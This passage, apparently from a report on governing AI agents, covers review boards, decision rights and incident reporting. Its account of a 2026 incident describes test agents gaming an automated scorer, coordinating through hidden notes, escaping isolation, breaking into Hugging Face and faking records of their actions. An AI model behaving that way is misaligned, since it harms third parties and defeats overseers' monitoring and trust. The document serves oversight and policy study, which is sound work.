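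Who should bear the cost of wrongful refusals can't be decided from these figures. The approval limit applies only to payments, so the agent could refuse a valid £400 claim without anyone at the shop seeing it, and the refusal would look like a saving in the shop's accounts.

Suppose the agent refuses 100 claims a day, 20 of them wrongly. Staff could check every refusal in 3 hours 20 minutes. The shop could instead rely on customers to appeal, which is cheaper for the shop but takes customers time, and some of them will give up. The law sets a minimum, since a customer with a legal right to a refund keeps that right whatever the agent decides. Beyond that, the board has to decide how much the shop should spend to spare customers the trouble of appealing.

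*Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divides accountability into responsibility, auditability and redress (a way to put things right for people who are harmed). A named owner and a complete log would provide only the first two. To provide redress, the shop might promise that a person will look at any disputed refusal within a day.

### Turning conditions into technical limits

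A condition in the board's minutes has no effect on the agent until someone builds it into the software. AGENTSAFE does this with a rule engine similar to the gate Uchibeke tested. Engineers write a rule for each risk in the register and apply least privilege by running each tool in its own restricted environment.

If an action is serious enough to need human approval, the software shows a reviewer the proposed action, the reason for it and its likely result. The reviewer can approve, change or refuse the action, and the system keeps a signed record of the decision. The company can then count how often reviewers overrule the agent. If they never do, either the agent is very good or the reviewers have stopped checking. The system also saves each version of the rules, so an investigator can see which limits applied when something went wrong.

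Khan and colleagues want companies to be able to slow an agent down, pause it, cut it off from sensitive systems, or shut it down permanently. The refund agent could lose its access to payments but go on answering questions about deliveries. These options make it easier to intervene early, because staff don't have to choose between ignoring a warning and closing the whole service.

Companies would also set targets for how fast and how reliably they can stop an agent. In the healthcare example, the system must halt unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds, at least 99.9% of the time. Such a target covers only violations the software recognises, so a fast stop would prevent very little of the loss from a fraud that the shop takes four hours to notice.

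AGENTSAFE is a design, and Khan and colleagues report no test results for it. They plan to run agents through 50 to 100 scenarios and take measurements that include how many prompt injections the controls block and whether the agents' actions affect some groups disproportionately. They would then combine the results into a single score. A board should also ask for the separate results, since the combined score could hide unfair refusals if protection against fraud is strong.

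Khan and colleagues describe the framework as grounded in ethics but leave explicit methods for making ethical decisions to future work, so the framework gives a board little help in choosing the rules.

### What changes between meetings

If the board meets monthly, the agent will handle about 60,000 refunds between meetings. In that time, the model's developer may release an update, a supplier may change a tool, and fraudsters may discover the approval limit. Bain's *Agentic AI Governance Risk and Controls for Business Leaders* warns that a company inherits weaknesses from tools and models that others can change without notice. Bain argues that assessments and review meetings help but don't scale to hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day, so controls have to be built into the platform that runs the agents.

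IBM's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), on managing the risks of AI models in finance, similarly expects people to set limits on agents' work because they can't approve every output. Both companies sell services in this area and have an interest in recommending a new approach, but no committee could review 2,000 refunds a day.

A board that meets monthly therefore has to approve a range of behaviour and decide in advance which changes fall outside it. The shop might adopt these rules:

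| Event | Immediate response | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| New tool that only reads data | Engineers test it in isolation | The agent's owner and a security engineer |
| New tool that can pay, send or delete | The platform blocks it | The board |
| New model or model version | Engineers repeat the original tests before switching, if the supplier allows it | The owner if results hold up, otherwise the board |
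| Higher refund limit or access to more data | The old permissions stay in force | The board |
| Unusual rise in refunds or refusals | Staff check a sample, and pause payments if necessary | The owner, who reports it to the board |
| Security breach or serious harm to customers | Engineers stop the agent | A named executive, after the board reviews the cause |

Under these rules, the agent keeps its old limits until someone approves new ones, so a delay by the board somewhat inconveniences the shop but doesn't increase the risk. Model updates are an exception if the supplier makes them without asking. To detect such changes, engineers could run the same few hundred test claims every day and compare the results.

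Small changes can also add up. The owner might approve ten minor tools in a year, each harmless on its own, and end up with an agent quite different from the one the board reviewed. If the original approval expired, perhaps after six months, the board would have to review the whole system again.

Two of Singapore's case studies show parts of this approach in use. Rajah & Tann report that GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, first offered coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without external tools. Before other agencies got access, GovTech set up central logging, tested the agents against attacks, and reduced the burden on the people approving the agents' actions.

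Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for approval by default before it edits files, runs commands or uses external tools. Users can change these settings, but if automated monitoring flags a command as suspicious, a person must approve it even if the user had already allowed it. In effect, this is a small review that doesn't have to wait for a meeting. The case studies describe how the companies organised their controls, but the summary gives no figures for how many failures the controls prevented.

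### How Singapore's framework divides the work

In its framework, Singapore's IMDA asks firms to allocate responsibilities among their teams and gives a division into four groups as an example. It does not require a review board.

Senior decision makers, such as directors and department heads, set the goals for agents and the uses the firm permits, including limits on data. They also decide how the firm manages risk and escalates problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents and teach people to use them. Cybersecurity teams set minimum protections and regularly attack the agents to find weaknesses. Employees who use the agents take training, follow the firm's policies, report faults and are responsible for "ethical and responsible usage".

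IMDA doesn't give legal staff or ethics reviewers a group of their own. It lists biased or unfair actions among the risks, such as in hiring or awarding grants, but doesn't name a team to look for them. At the shop, the job might fall to customer service staff, who see individual complaints and can't easily tell whether the agent treats one group of customers worse than another. Mayer Brown uses a similar list of four groups. It adds data privacy staff to the cybersecurity group and treats legal compliance as a separate task, but it doesn't mention ethics reviewers either.

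IMDA also says a firm's contracts with AI suppliers should cover security, performance and data protection. If a supplier's product lacks features such as detailed logs, the firm should consider another product or give the agent a more limited job. IMDA says customers should know that they are dealing with an agent and what it may decide, and should have a human to contact if they are unhappy with a decision. That contact would give the refund agent's customers at least a basic form of redress.

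The framework is voluntary, though Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A firm can follow all of the framework's advice and still have nobody with the authority to refuse an agent's launch.

### Designing a board

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies five main choices for a company setting up such a board: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. The paper is written mainly for companies that develop advanced AI and focuses on risks to many people's lives, so a shop would have to adapt its advice.

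A board could advise the directors, oversee the release of new systems, help with risk assessments, check how the company manages risk, interpret the company's ethical principles, and receive reports from whistleblowers. Approving an agent is most similar to overseeing a release. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may do their own assessments less thoroughly if they rely on the board's. A board for agents could reduce this risk by refusing to consider a case until each department has signed its part of the evidence.

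An external review board is a separate organisation working under contract, so its members have less to fear from the company's managers. An internal board can get information more easily, but senior management can dissolve it whenever it likes. An internal board still seems more practical for most decisions about agents, because those decisions depend on logs, permissions and other details that change often.

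Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. They found that most existing boards had 10 to 20 members. Larger boards can handle more cases but find it harder to agree. How much time members can give also matters. An earlier ethics board at Axon, which makes equipment for police forces, had only two official meetings a year. That schedule might suit a board that advises on general policy, but a company that adds a new tool every week would need a small group that can meet at short notice.

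Procedural rules can change what a board decides. A board needs a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part in a vote, and a rule on what majority is enough. On a board with ten voting members, a majority of the whole board is six, but if the rule counts only those present and seven attend, four votes are enough. Schuett and colleagues point out that setting these requirements too high can bias a board towards inaction, and that a board that can't call emergency meetings may respond too late.

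A review board needs money, information and outside expertise. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram, had an annual budget of $20 million. An internal board for a shop would need far less money. Any board that depends on management for information may get a biased picture. The detailed logs that agents can produce partly solve this problem, because board members who can search them don't have to rely entirely on the product team's summary.

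### Advice, a veto or one accountable executive

Regardless of who sits on a board, its influence depends on decision rights, which are the written rules on who may approve, veto, pause or stop an agent. Three arrangements are plausible for the shop.

| Arrangement | If the board objects | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory board | The product manager can launch anyway | Quick and easy to set up | Managers can ignore it under pressure |
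| Board with a veto | The agent cannot launch | Objections have real force | Slower, and responsibility is spread among the members |
| Executive advised by a board | The executive decides and explains why in writing | One person answers for the result | The executive may benefit from a launch |

An advisory board can still have some influence. Schuett and colleagues note that its members can publish their views or resign, and that employees may protest if the company ignores the board. This kind of pressure works better in large public controversies than in deciding whether a refund limit should be £50 or £100.

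A veto gives ethics and legal staff more protection against a manager with a deadline. Schuett and colleagues think boards with legally binding powers are likely to be more effective, but expect many companies to resist creating them. An external board can get such powers by contract, although the worst a company legally faces for ignoring it is liability for breach of contract. It is very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Its veto is a company rule, which senior management can change.

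A single executive can decide quickly and cannot claim that someone else was responsible. This arrangement works badly if the executive's bonus depends on the agent's savings, so the shop should choose someone whose pay doesn't. It could also require the executive to send the directors a written explanation after overruling the board.

Schuett and colleagues rely on reasoning and examples and do not measure which arrangement prevents the most harm. For the refund agent, the third arrangement looks most suitable, because many decisions are small and urgent and somebody has to be responsible for the choice about wrongful refusals. A veto makes more sense for agents that could cause serious or irreversible harm, such as one that decides on medical treatment, where it may be worth waiting while the board debates.

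In all three arrangements, security engineers can still stop the agent immediately. The shop has time to consult other people before restarting it, so the executive should approve the restart after hearing from the engineers about the cause and from customer service about the people still waiting for their money.

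## Do review boards change what companies do?

Review boards have changed individual products and stopped some sales, but no published study seems to have measured whether they reduce incidents involving AI agents. Research on governing agents is still mostly theoretical. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) reviewed 21 peer-reviewed papers from 2020 to 2025 and classed only one as empirical, a qualitative study of practitioners' views. The evidence on boards therefore comes mainly from companies' experience with other kinds of AI, and from universities and hospitals, where ethics committees can block research before it starts.

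### Microsoft's sensitive-uses review

Microsoft's review of high-risk AI began in the Aether Committee, an internal group that the scientist Eric Horvitz and the company's president, Brad Smith, founded in 2016. In 2017, as Horvitz recounts in *Aether Committee*, one of its working groups proposed special review for products that could seriously injure someone physically or psychologically, affect their legal position or opportunities in life, or restrict their human rights. Microsoft moved the review to a new Office of Responsible AI in 2019, and Aether now mainly advises on emerging problems.

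*Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a Microsoft training page, gives an example from the Aether period. A law enforcement agency wanted to use face recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. An employee submitted all three uses for review. A "Responsible AI Champ", who links local staff with the central reviewers, gathered the facts and passed the cases to the working group.

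The group refused to support the traffic stops. It thought the technology was too immature, and Microsoft cites research showing that such systems misidentify women and minorities more often, which could lead to wrongful arrests. It agreed to a trial version of the two prison uses, provided that people stayed in control and the agency trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else. The agency dropped the traffic-stop plan. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft turned down facial-recognition sales on human rights concerns* reports that Smith described refusing a very similar request from a Californian agency. This may be the same case.

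Horvitz told a conference in 2018 that the committee "has teeth" and that "significant sales have been cut off", GeekWire reported. Microsoft then told Business Insider that it had not cut off any existing customers, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft gives up "significant sales" over AI ethics concerns*. Horvitz must therefore have meant prospective sales. Turning away a new customer is usually easier than withdrawing a product that an existing customer relies on.

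In these examples, the reviewers disagreed with customers and probably with Microsoft's own sales staff. They did not have to overrule the senior leadership team, which makes the final decision on novel, high-impact cases. The examples show that Microsoft's executives have sometimes let reviewers cost the company money, but they don't show what happens when the executives themselves want a product the reviewers oppose.

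Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,900 submissions for sensitive-use review since 2019. Over 450 of them arrived between July 2025 and June 2026, about nine a week, and more than 30% of those involved agents or similar autonomous features. These figures measure the reviewers' workload, but a company could review every agent it builds without changing any of them. The number of refusals and the conditions imposed would be better evidence of the review's effect.

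One of the agents was Copilot Cowork, which can send emails and manage calendars for office workers. It qualified for review because it acts on its own. The sensitive-uses team worked with Microsoft's red team to identify the main risks, including prompt injection and inaccurate work. Before release, the product team made Cowork ask for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. Cowork also refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or profile people by protected characteristics, such as race.

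A security review alone might have missed the rule about employees, because an agent that rates staff at their manager's request does nothing unauthorised. Microsoft doesn't say which of these controls the reviewers demanded and which the product team would have added anyway. Cowork can also access everything its user can open, which keeps it within the user's authority but is looser than least privilege.

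The reviewers' influence is clearer in a medical product. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. To meet the sensitive-uses team's requirements, engineers left the feature off by default and kept each draft out of the patient's record until the radiologist approved it. By the end of a public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged, but Microsoft's figures don't show whether the drafts were good or busy doctors had stopped reading them closely.

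### Outside advisers at Google and Axon

Google's external advisory council ended too quickly to influence any product. Walker (2019) announced it on March 26, 2019, in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. Its eight members included a privacy economist, a philosopher and a former US diplomat. They were to meet four times that year to advise on problems such as face recognition, but they could not stop a product.

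Within a week of Google announcing its AI ethics council, one person had declined to join and staff had petitioned against another, BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported. Google dissolved the council on April 4, nine days after the announcement, and said it would find other ways to get outside opinions. The dispute shows that employees and outsiders can reject a board before it starts work, especially if the company chooses the members without consulting them. It doesn't show how Google would have responded to unwelcome advice, because it was about who should sit on the council.

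The advisory ethics board at Axon, the police equipment maker, had successes as well as a public failure. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine departing members credited the board with persuading Axon to leave face recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. They also acknowledged that the company had sometimes rejected their advice.

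In spring 2022, Axon's ethics board considered a small trial of drones carrying Tasers, which police would use only where they might otherwise fire a gun. It voted 8–4 against the trial. Because Axon could go ahead anyway, the board also specified the controls a responsible trial would need and began writing a public report.

A few weeks later, on June 2, Axon announced a much bigger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, with live camera surveillance, after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde. The board had pleaded with the company to hold back. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), the board's former chair, Barry Friedman, said its operating principles required Axon to consult it before going public. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, believed the drones could save lives and wanted a public debate about them, according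 to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

Nine of the 12 members announced their resignations on June 6, and Axon halted the project at around the same time, but it isn't clear that the resignations caused this. Al-Sibai, in *Most of Company's Ethics Board Resigns in Disgust Over Taser-Wielding Drones*, describes the company as already backing down when the members left. The resignations may have made the plan harder to revive, but they also removed most of its internal opponents.

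The board's earlier success on face recognition also proved temporary. In December 2025, Axon began testing the technology with police in Edmonton, Canada, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. Friedman objected that there had been too little public debate and expert vetting. Smith called the trial early research rather than a product launch. The board had delayed police use of Axon's face recognition by about six years, a considerable effect for a group with no veto, but the company could reverse the decision once it was ready.

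### Making money conditional on review

Stanford University gave a review more force by releasing money from certain grant programmes only after researchers complete the review. Applicants write a statement of the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes.

In *Ethics and society review*, Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues (2021) surveyed and interviewed researchers who had been through the review in the panel's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme. Of those who answered, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%), and all were willing to submit future projects. The panel most often raised possible harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, military or other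 harmful uses, and unrepresentative data.

This evaluation is better evidence than the company cases because the researchers asked everyone the same questions about a defined process, but it is still limited. The width of the intervals implies only about two dozen answers, and the respondents judged their own projects with no comparison group. They may also have been reluctant to criticise a panel their grants depended on. The evaluation measured changes to research plans, so it couldn't establish whether those changes prevented any harm.

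A company could copy the funding rule by withholding an agent's accounts until the review is complete. If the payment system issues no credentials before then, a product manager can't quietly skip the review. The online shop in the refund example could enforce its board's conditions this way without giving the board a permanent veto.

### What responsible-AI staff report

People who do ethics work inside companies describe less influence than the published case studies suggest. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development. The study found that company policies often had little connection with what product teams did. Launch dates took priority, ethical improvements were hard to express in the metrics managers rewarded, and frequent reorganisations broke up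 the relationships staff relied on. Workers who raised problems took a personal risk, particularly if they came from marginalised groups.

*Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 26 practitioners. Many said that responsible AI work began only after pressure from customers, regulators or the press, and that nobody was clearly accountable for it.

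Interviews are useful for learning how a formal process fails, which a company's own account may leave out. They can't show how common the failures are, and frustrated staff may be more willing to talk. Both studies also predate most commercial agents. Still, their findings suggest that, to be effective, a board has to see a product before the launch date is fixed, and its staff need protection when they object.

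### Do research ethics committees protect people?

Research ethics committees are the closest thing to a long-running test of boards with a veto. In the United States, they are called institutional review boards, and most federally funded research on people needs their approval before it can begin. Committees typically include scientists, at least one non-scientist and at least one person from outside the institution.

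Institutional review boards (IRBs) have been used for decades, but researchers know little about how well they protect people who take part in research. *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) found 43 studies of US boards. The studies described the boards' membership and procedures, and many showed that different boards treated similar research differently. They lacked evidence on whether the boards made participants safer.

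*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery, Kowalski and colleagues, 2006) provides some of the clearest evidence of delay and inconsistency among review boards. It describes one observational study that needed approval at 43 US veterans' health sites. One site exempted the study from review, 10 gave it a fast review, 31 required a full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, or roughly 109 hours per site.

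The 43 sites can't all have been right about the same low-risk study, so at least some of this effort was wasted. But a study of routine care is a poor test of whether committees stop dangerous experiments, so the result doesn't show that they are useless. Their main benefit may be deterring researchers from submitting the worst ideas, which wouldn't show up in a count of refusals.

Companies can deal with inconsistency more easily because one central board can keep a record of its decisions. Microsoft's reviewers look for precedents before escalating a case. A firm could also occasionally send the same agent to two separate groups of reviewers. If one group allowed the agent to issue £50 refunds without approval and the other rejected the agent, the firm would know that its rules were too vague.

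### Surveys of company boards

Most figures on how many companies have an AI board come from firms that sell advice or software. In a 2024 poll of more than 1,800 executives by the research company Gartner, 55% said their organisation had one. The share with a review board in the sense used here may be much lower, because an "AI board" could be a group that approves risky systems or one that mainly decides which AI projects to pay for. The poll also doesn't show how many boards cover agents, and it predates a sharp rise in their use. Raji and Bashir cite KPMG data in which the share of organisations deploying agents rose from 11% to 42% between the first and third quarters of 2025.

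The consultancy EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 2025 and reported that companies with oversight committees and real-time monitoring were more likely to see higher revenue and lower costs from AI. EY sells help with committees and monitoring. Well-run companies may be more likely both to set up committees and to make money from AI. Monitoring could also account for all of the benefit, since the result combines it with committees. The result is about profit, which may fall when a board makes an agent treat customers fairly.

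IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* deals more directly with incidents. Of the organisations it studied, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one. However, every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, and the share may have been the same among organisations that hadn't. The report also found that 97% of the organisations with a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper access controls for AI. This figure has no comparison group either, but it is consistent with the case for putting engineering first.

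Even with a large, independent survey, it would be hard to tell whether boards change what companies do by comparing companies. Big companies have more agents, and therefore more incidents, and are also more likely to have boards. Some companies create a board because something has already gone wrong. A good board may also find problems that the company would have missed. Suppose a company has 20 incidents a year but notices only a fifth of them, and so records four. If a new board halves the incidents to 10 but improves monitoring so that staff notice 80% of them, the company will record eight, and the board will appear to have doubled the number of incidents.

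### Are boards mainly for show?

Critics often describe ethics boards as reputation management, in which a company can announce a distinguished panel, enjoy the publicity and carry on as before. Google's council partly fits this description because it had famous members and no power, although nobody can know how the company would have used it. Axon's board fits it less well, because it changed several products over a number of years. Its members' reputations also gave them some leverage, since the company had to explain itself when they left, though that leverage is difficult to use more than once.

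There is better support for the worry that management will capture review boards. Axon could ignore a clear vote, Microsoft's executives make the final decision, and the staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed feared for their careers. Microsoft has added some protection by extending its whistleblower policy to concerns about AI and reporting regularly to a committee of its directors. Its Responsible AI Council, which oversees the programme, includes senior managers from sales and engineering. Their involvement makes decisions easier to carry out across the company, but it also means that people with sales targets help supervise the reviewers. If executives had to explain each overruling in writing, as the refund shop's would, directors or an outside auditor could check how often executives overrule reviewers.

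The complaint that ethics boards lack technical competence applies to some designs more than others. Microsoft's sensitive-uses team includes people with backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, data science, social science and law, and can consult specialists in privacy and human rights. Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* reported that Smith regretted that members had left before the company could address "their technical questions". But the members objected mainly to surveillance and to the idea that drones would stop school shootings. Better technical knowledge wouldn't have settled those objections. Technical knowledge matters more when reviewing agents, because a reviewer who doesn't understand permissions may approve a rule that the software can't enforce.

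Reviews can be slow, as the hospital study shows. Microsoft handles the volume by asking teams a few factual questions and automatically matching each product to the relevant requirements. It handled nearly 2,500 generative AI releases in the year to June 2026, compared with more than 1,300 in 2024, and only a minority of cases went through the sensitive-uses review. The increase shows that a large company can review many products, but the figures don't cover how long each team waits or how careful the reviews are. The need for speed is also a poor reason to bypass a board when a product is years away. Friedman pointed out that Axon itself didn't expect to have a drone for a couple of years, so it had plenty of time to consult.

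### How to measure a board's effect on agents

A randomised trial could answer the question more convincingly than a survey. Several companies would randomly assign medium-risk agents to two groups. Both groups would get the same engineering controls, security tests and monitoring. In one group, a board of security, legal and ethics staff would also review each agent and could change its permissions or block its launch. The trial would exclude the most dangerous agents, because it would be wrong to withhold a review they probably need.

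The companies would then follow every agent for six months. Reviewers who didn't know which group an agent belonged to would examine a random sample of its actions, so that a board couldn't look worse merely because it encouraged reporting. They would separately count security breaches, breaches of law, and people treated unfairly. The trial should also measure delays and count useful agents that never launched. The analysis would have to include agents the board refused in the board's group, since leaving them out would hide one way a board prevents harm.

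If 10% of agents normally have a serious incident within six months and a board reduces this to 5%, a trial would need about 430 agents in each group, or 860 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Microsoft's sensitive-uses team received roughly 135 agent cases in its latest year, so it would need more than six years to reach 860 on its own. But about 30% of the nearly 2,500 generative AI releases involved agents, or around 750 a year. A single very large company could therefore run the trial in less than two years if enough of those agents were suitable, and smaller companies could pool their agents.

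## Who must act, and who must be told, when an agent causes harm?

When an agent causes harm, somebody has to stop it, find out what it did, warn the people affected and report to the right authorities. Engineers can often stop it alone, but the other jobs require several groups to share what they know. In the best-documented case so far, staff at OpenAI noticed parts of the problem three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but nobody put the warnings together in time. US state law probably didn't require OpenAI to report the intrusion. A European bank whose agent failed might have to file its first report within hours, and would have to send similar facts to more than one authority.

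### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet. To measure the models' full ability, it turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. About 95% of the agents involved in the intrusion ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

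Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the intrusion. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They left each other notes in an internal store of software packages and found a way through the store to the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they expected to hold information about the test.

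Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 took part in the attack. The investigators work for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A few agents wrote that the attack was unethical and stayed out of it, but more than 90% of those active on the board during the attack joined in.

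The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI got its first warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board, along with other cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the software store to communicate, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

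On July 4, the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders investigating the next day found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. On July 6, they told JFrog, which makes the software, about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

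The break-in at Hugging Face began on Saturday, July 11. Hugging Face noticed it first, during the following week, after a system that uses AI to sort security alerts connected several suspicious signals. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on July 16, five days after it began. By then, the company had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible. The Decoder reported that the company had contacted the FBI.

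On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in the software store. By then, the agents were also breaking into OpenAI's internal systems. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the address of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on July 21.

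OpenAI raised the decisive alert eight days after the break-in began and more than seven weeks after the first sighting in May. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters sources who said OpenAI didn't know what had happened until Hugging Face's post. This is consistent with OpenAI's own timeline, in which the company made the connection four days after the post.

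### Where the handovers failed and held

| Group | Decisions in this incident | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Security engineers | Whether to stop the test, cut off access and rebuild damaged systems | They let the test continue on June 27, and contained the July 5 compromise the same day |
| Staff responsible for model behaviour | Whether the agents' notes to each other were a sign of a wider problem | The leaders handling the July 5 compromise did not know how significant the notes were |
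| Lawyers | How to advise on the response and bring in outside experts | Outside lawyers and the experts assisting them, including the security company CrowdStrike, joined the response |
| Public authorities | Whether the law required a report, and whether to investigate | California's emergency office found no duty to report; the state's attorney general opened an investigation |

The most important failure was in communication between the people who knew how the agents were behaving and the people repairing the systems. On July 5, the responders closed the routes they knew the agents had used, which would have been sensible against an ordinary intruder. But the agents still had impossible tasks and a strong tendency to keep trying, so they looked for another route. Somebody responsible for model behaviour might have asked why isolated agents were cooperating and whether it was safe to run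 the test again.

On June 27, the staff on call let the test continue even though they already knew about both the message board and the unusual network activity. Better communication would not have been enough, because they also needed a rule telling them that such behaviour was serious enough to stop the test. OpenAI is now writing such rules, which will specify which teams must respond and who may pause activity, notify affected companies and approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

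The June alert shows that detection helps only if the person who receives the alert acts on it, which is a reason to doubt that this was mainly an engineering failure. Better monitoring might still have helped. OpenAI's software for monitoring its models' written reasoning wasn't running on these tests, and the company estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after learning what the agents had done.

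Other handovers worked. OpenAI told JFrog about the first flaw a day after discovering the compromise, and told Hugging Face about its agents' likely involvement on the day it found the evidence. The companies then compared records and continued the investigation together.

A response plan should also anticipate that safeguards on commercial AI models may hinder an investigation. When Hugging Face's staff asked such models to analyse the attack logs, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

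### How independent is the evidence?

Outsiders know much more about the agents' behaviour than about OpenAI's decisions. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They reviewed about 1,300 records of individual agents' reasoning and actions, along with the contents of the message board. OpenAI chose the dates they covered, June 26 to July 13, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

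The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They acknowledged that these agents made mistakes and said they couldn't rule out deliberate deception. About 7% of the records also contained actions that agents had faked as an experiment, although all the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious.

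The agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The May warning was also outside the agreed dates. As a result, almost everything known about the failed handovers comes from OpenAI. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, quoted Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, as praising the investigators' work but saying it barely touched on OpenAI's "organizational failures". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, may be able to find out more because his office can demand evidence. Members of Congress have also asked OpenAI for records, with little success.

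### Did the law require a report?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. At a hearing on August 10, an official from the emergency office said that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold".

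Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. The law has four categories of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category applies only if all of these conditions are true:

- The model uses deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
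- It does so outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.
- The incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The second condition was arguably true, because OpenAI designed ExploitGym to measure hacking skill and didn't intend the agents to attack a real company. The first was unclear when Arnold and Llerena wrote in July. It became somewhat easier to argue on August 26, when Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had tried to falsify records of their own actions. But the agents seemed to be trying to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could dispute whether that counts as deceiving the developer. The last condition is the hardest to establish, because the intrusion injured nobody and the known financial damage was limited.

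The emergency office had taken its position 16 days before the investigators published their findings. This illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, which is that a company has to decide whether an incident involved deception or catastrophic risk before it must report, but often only a thorough investigation can answer those questions. They would instead require companies to report unexpected behaviour, serious security failures and signs of dangerous new capabilities, including in models used only internally. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition as California, so they have the same gap.

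OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes OpenAI's report on a separate incident, in which its agents took over a disused German website in the spring and used it to exchange messages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed the report but wouldn't say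 when, so outsiders can't judge whether it was prompt.

### A bank's agent and its deadlines

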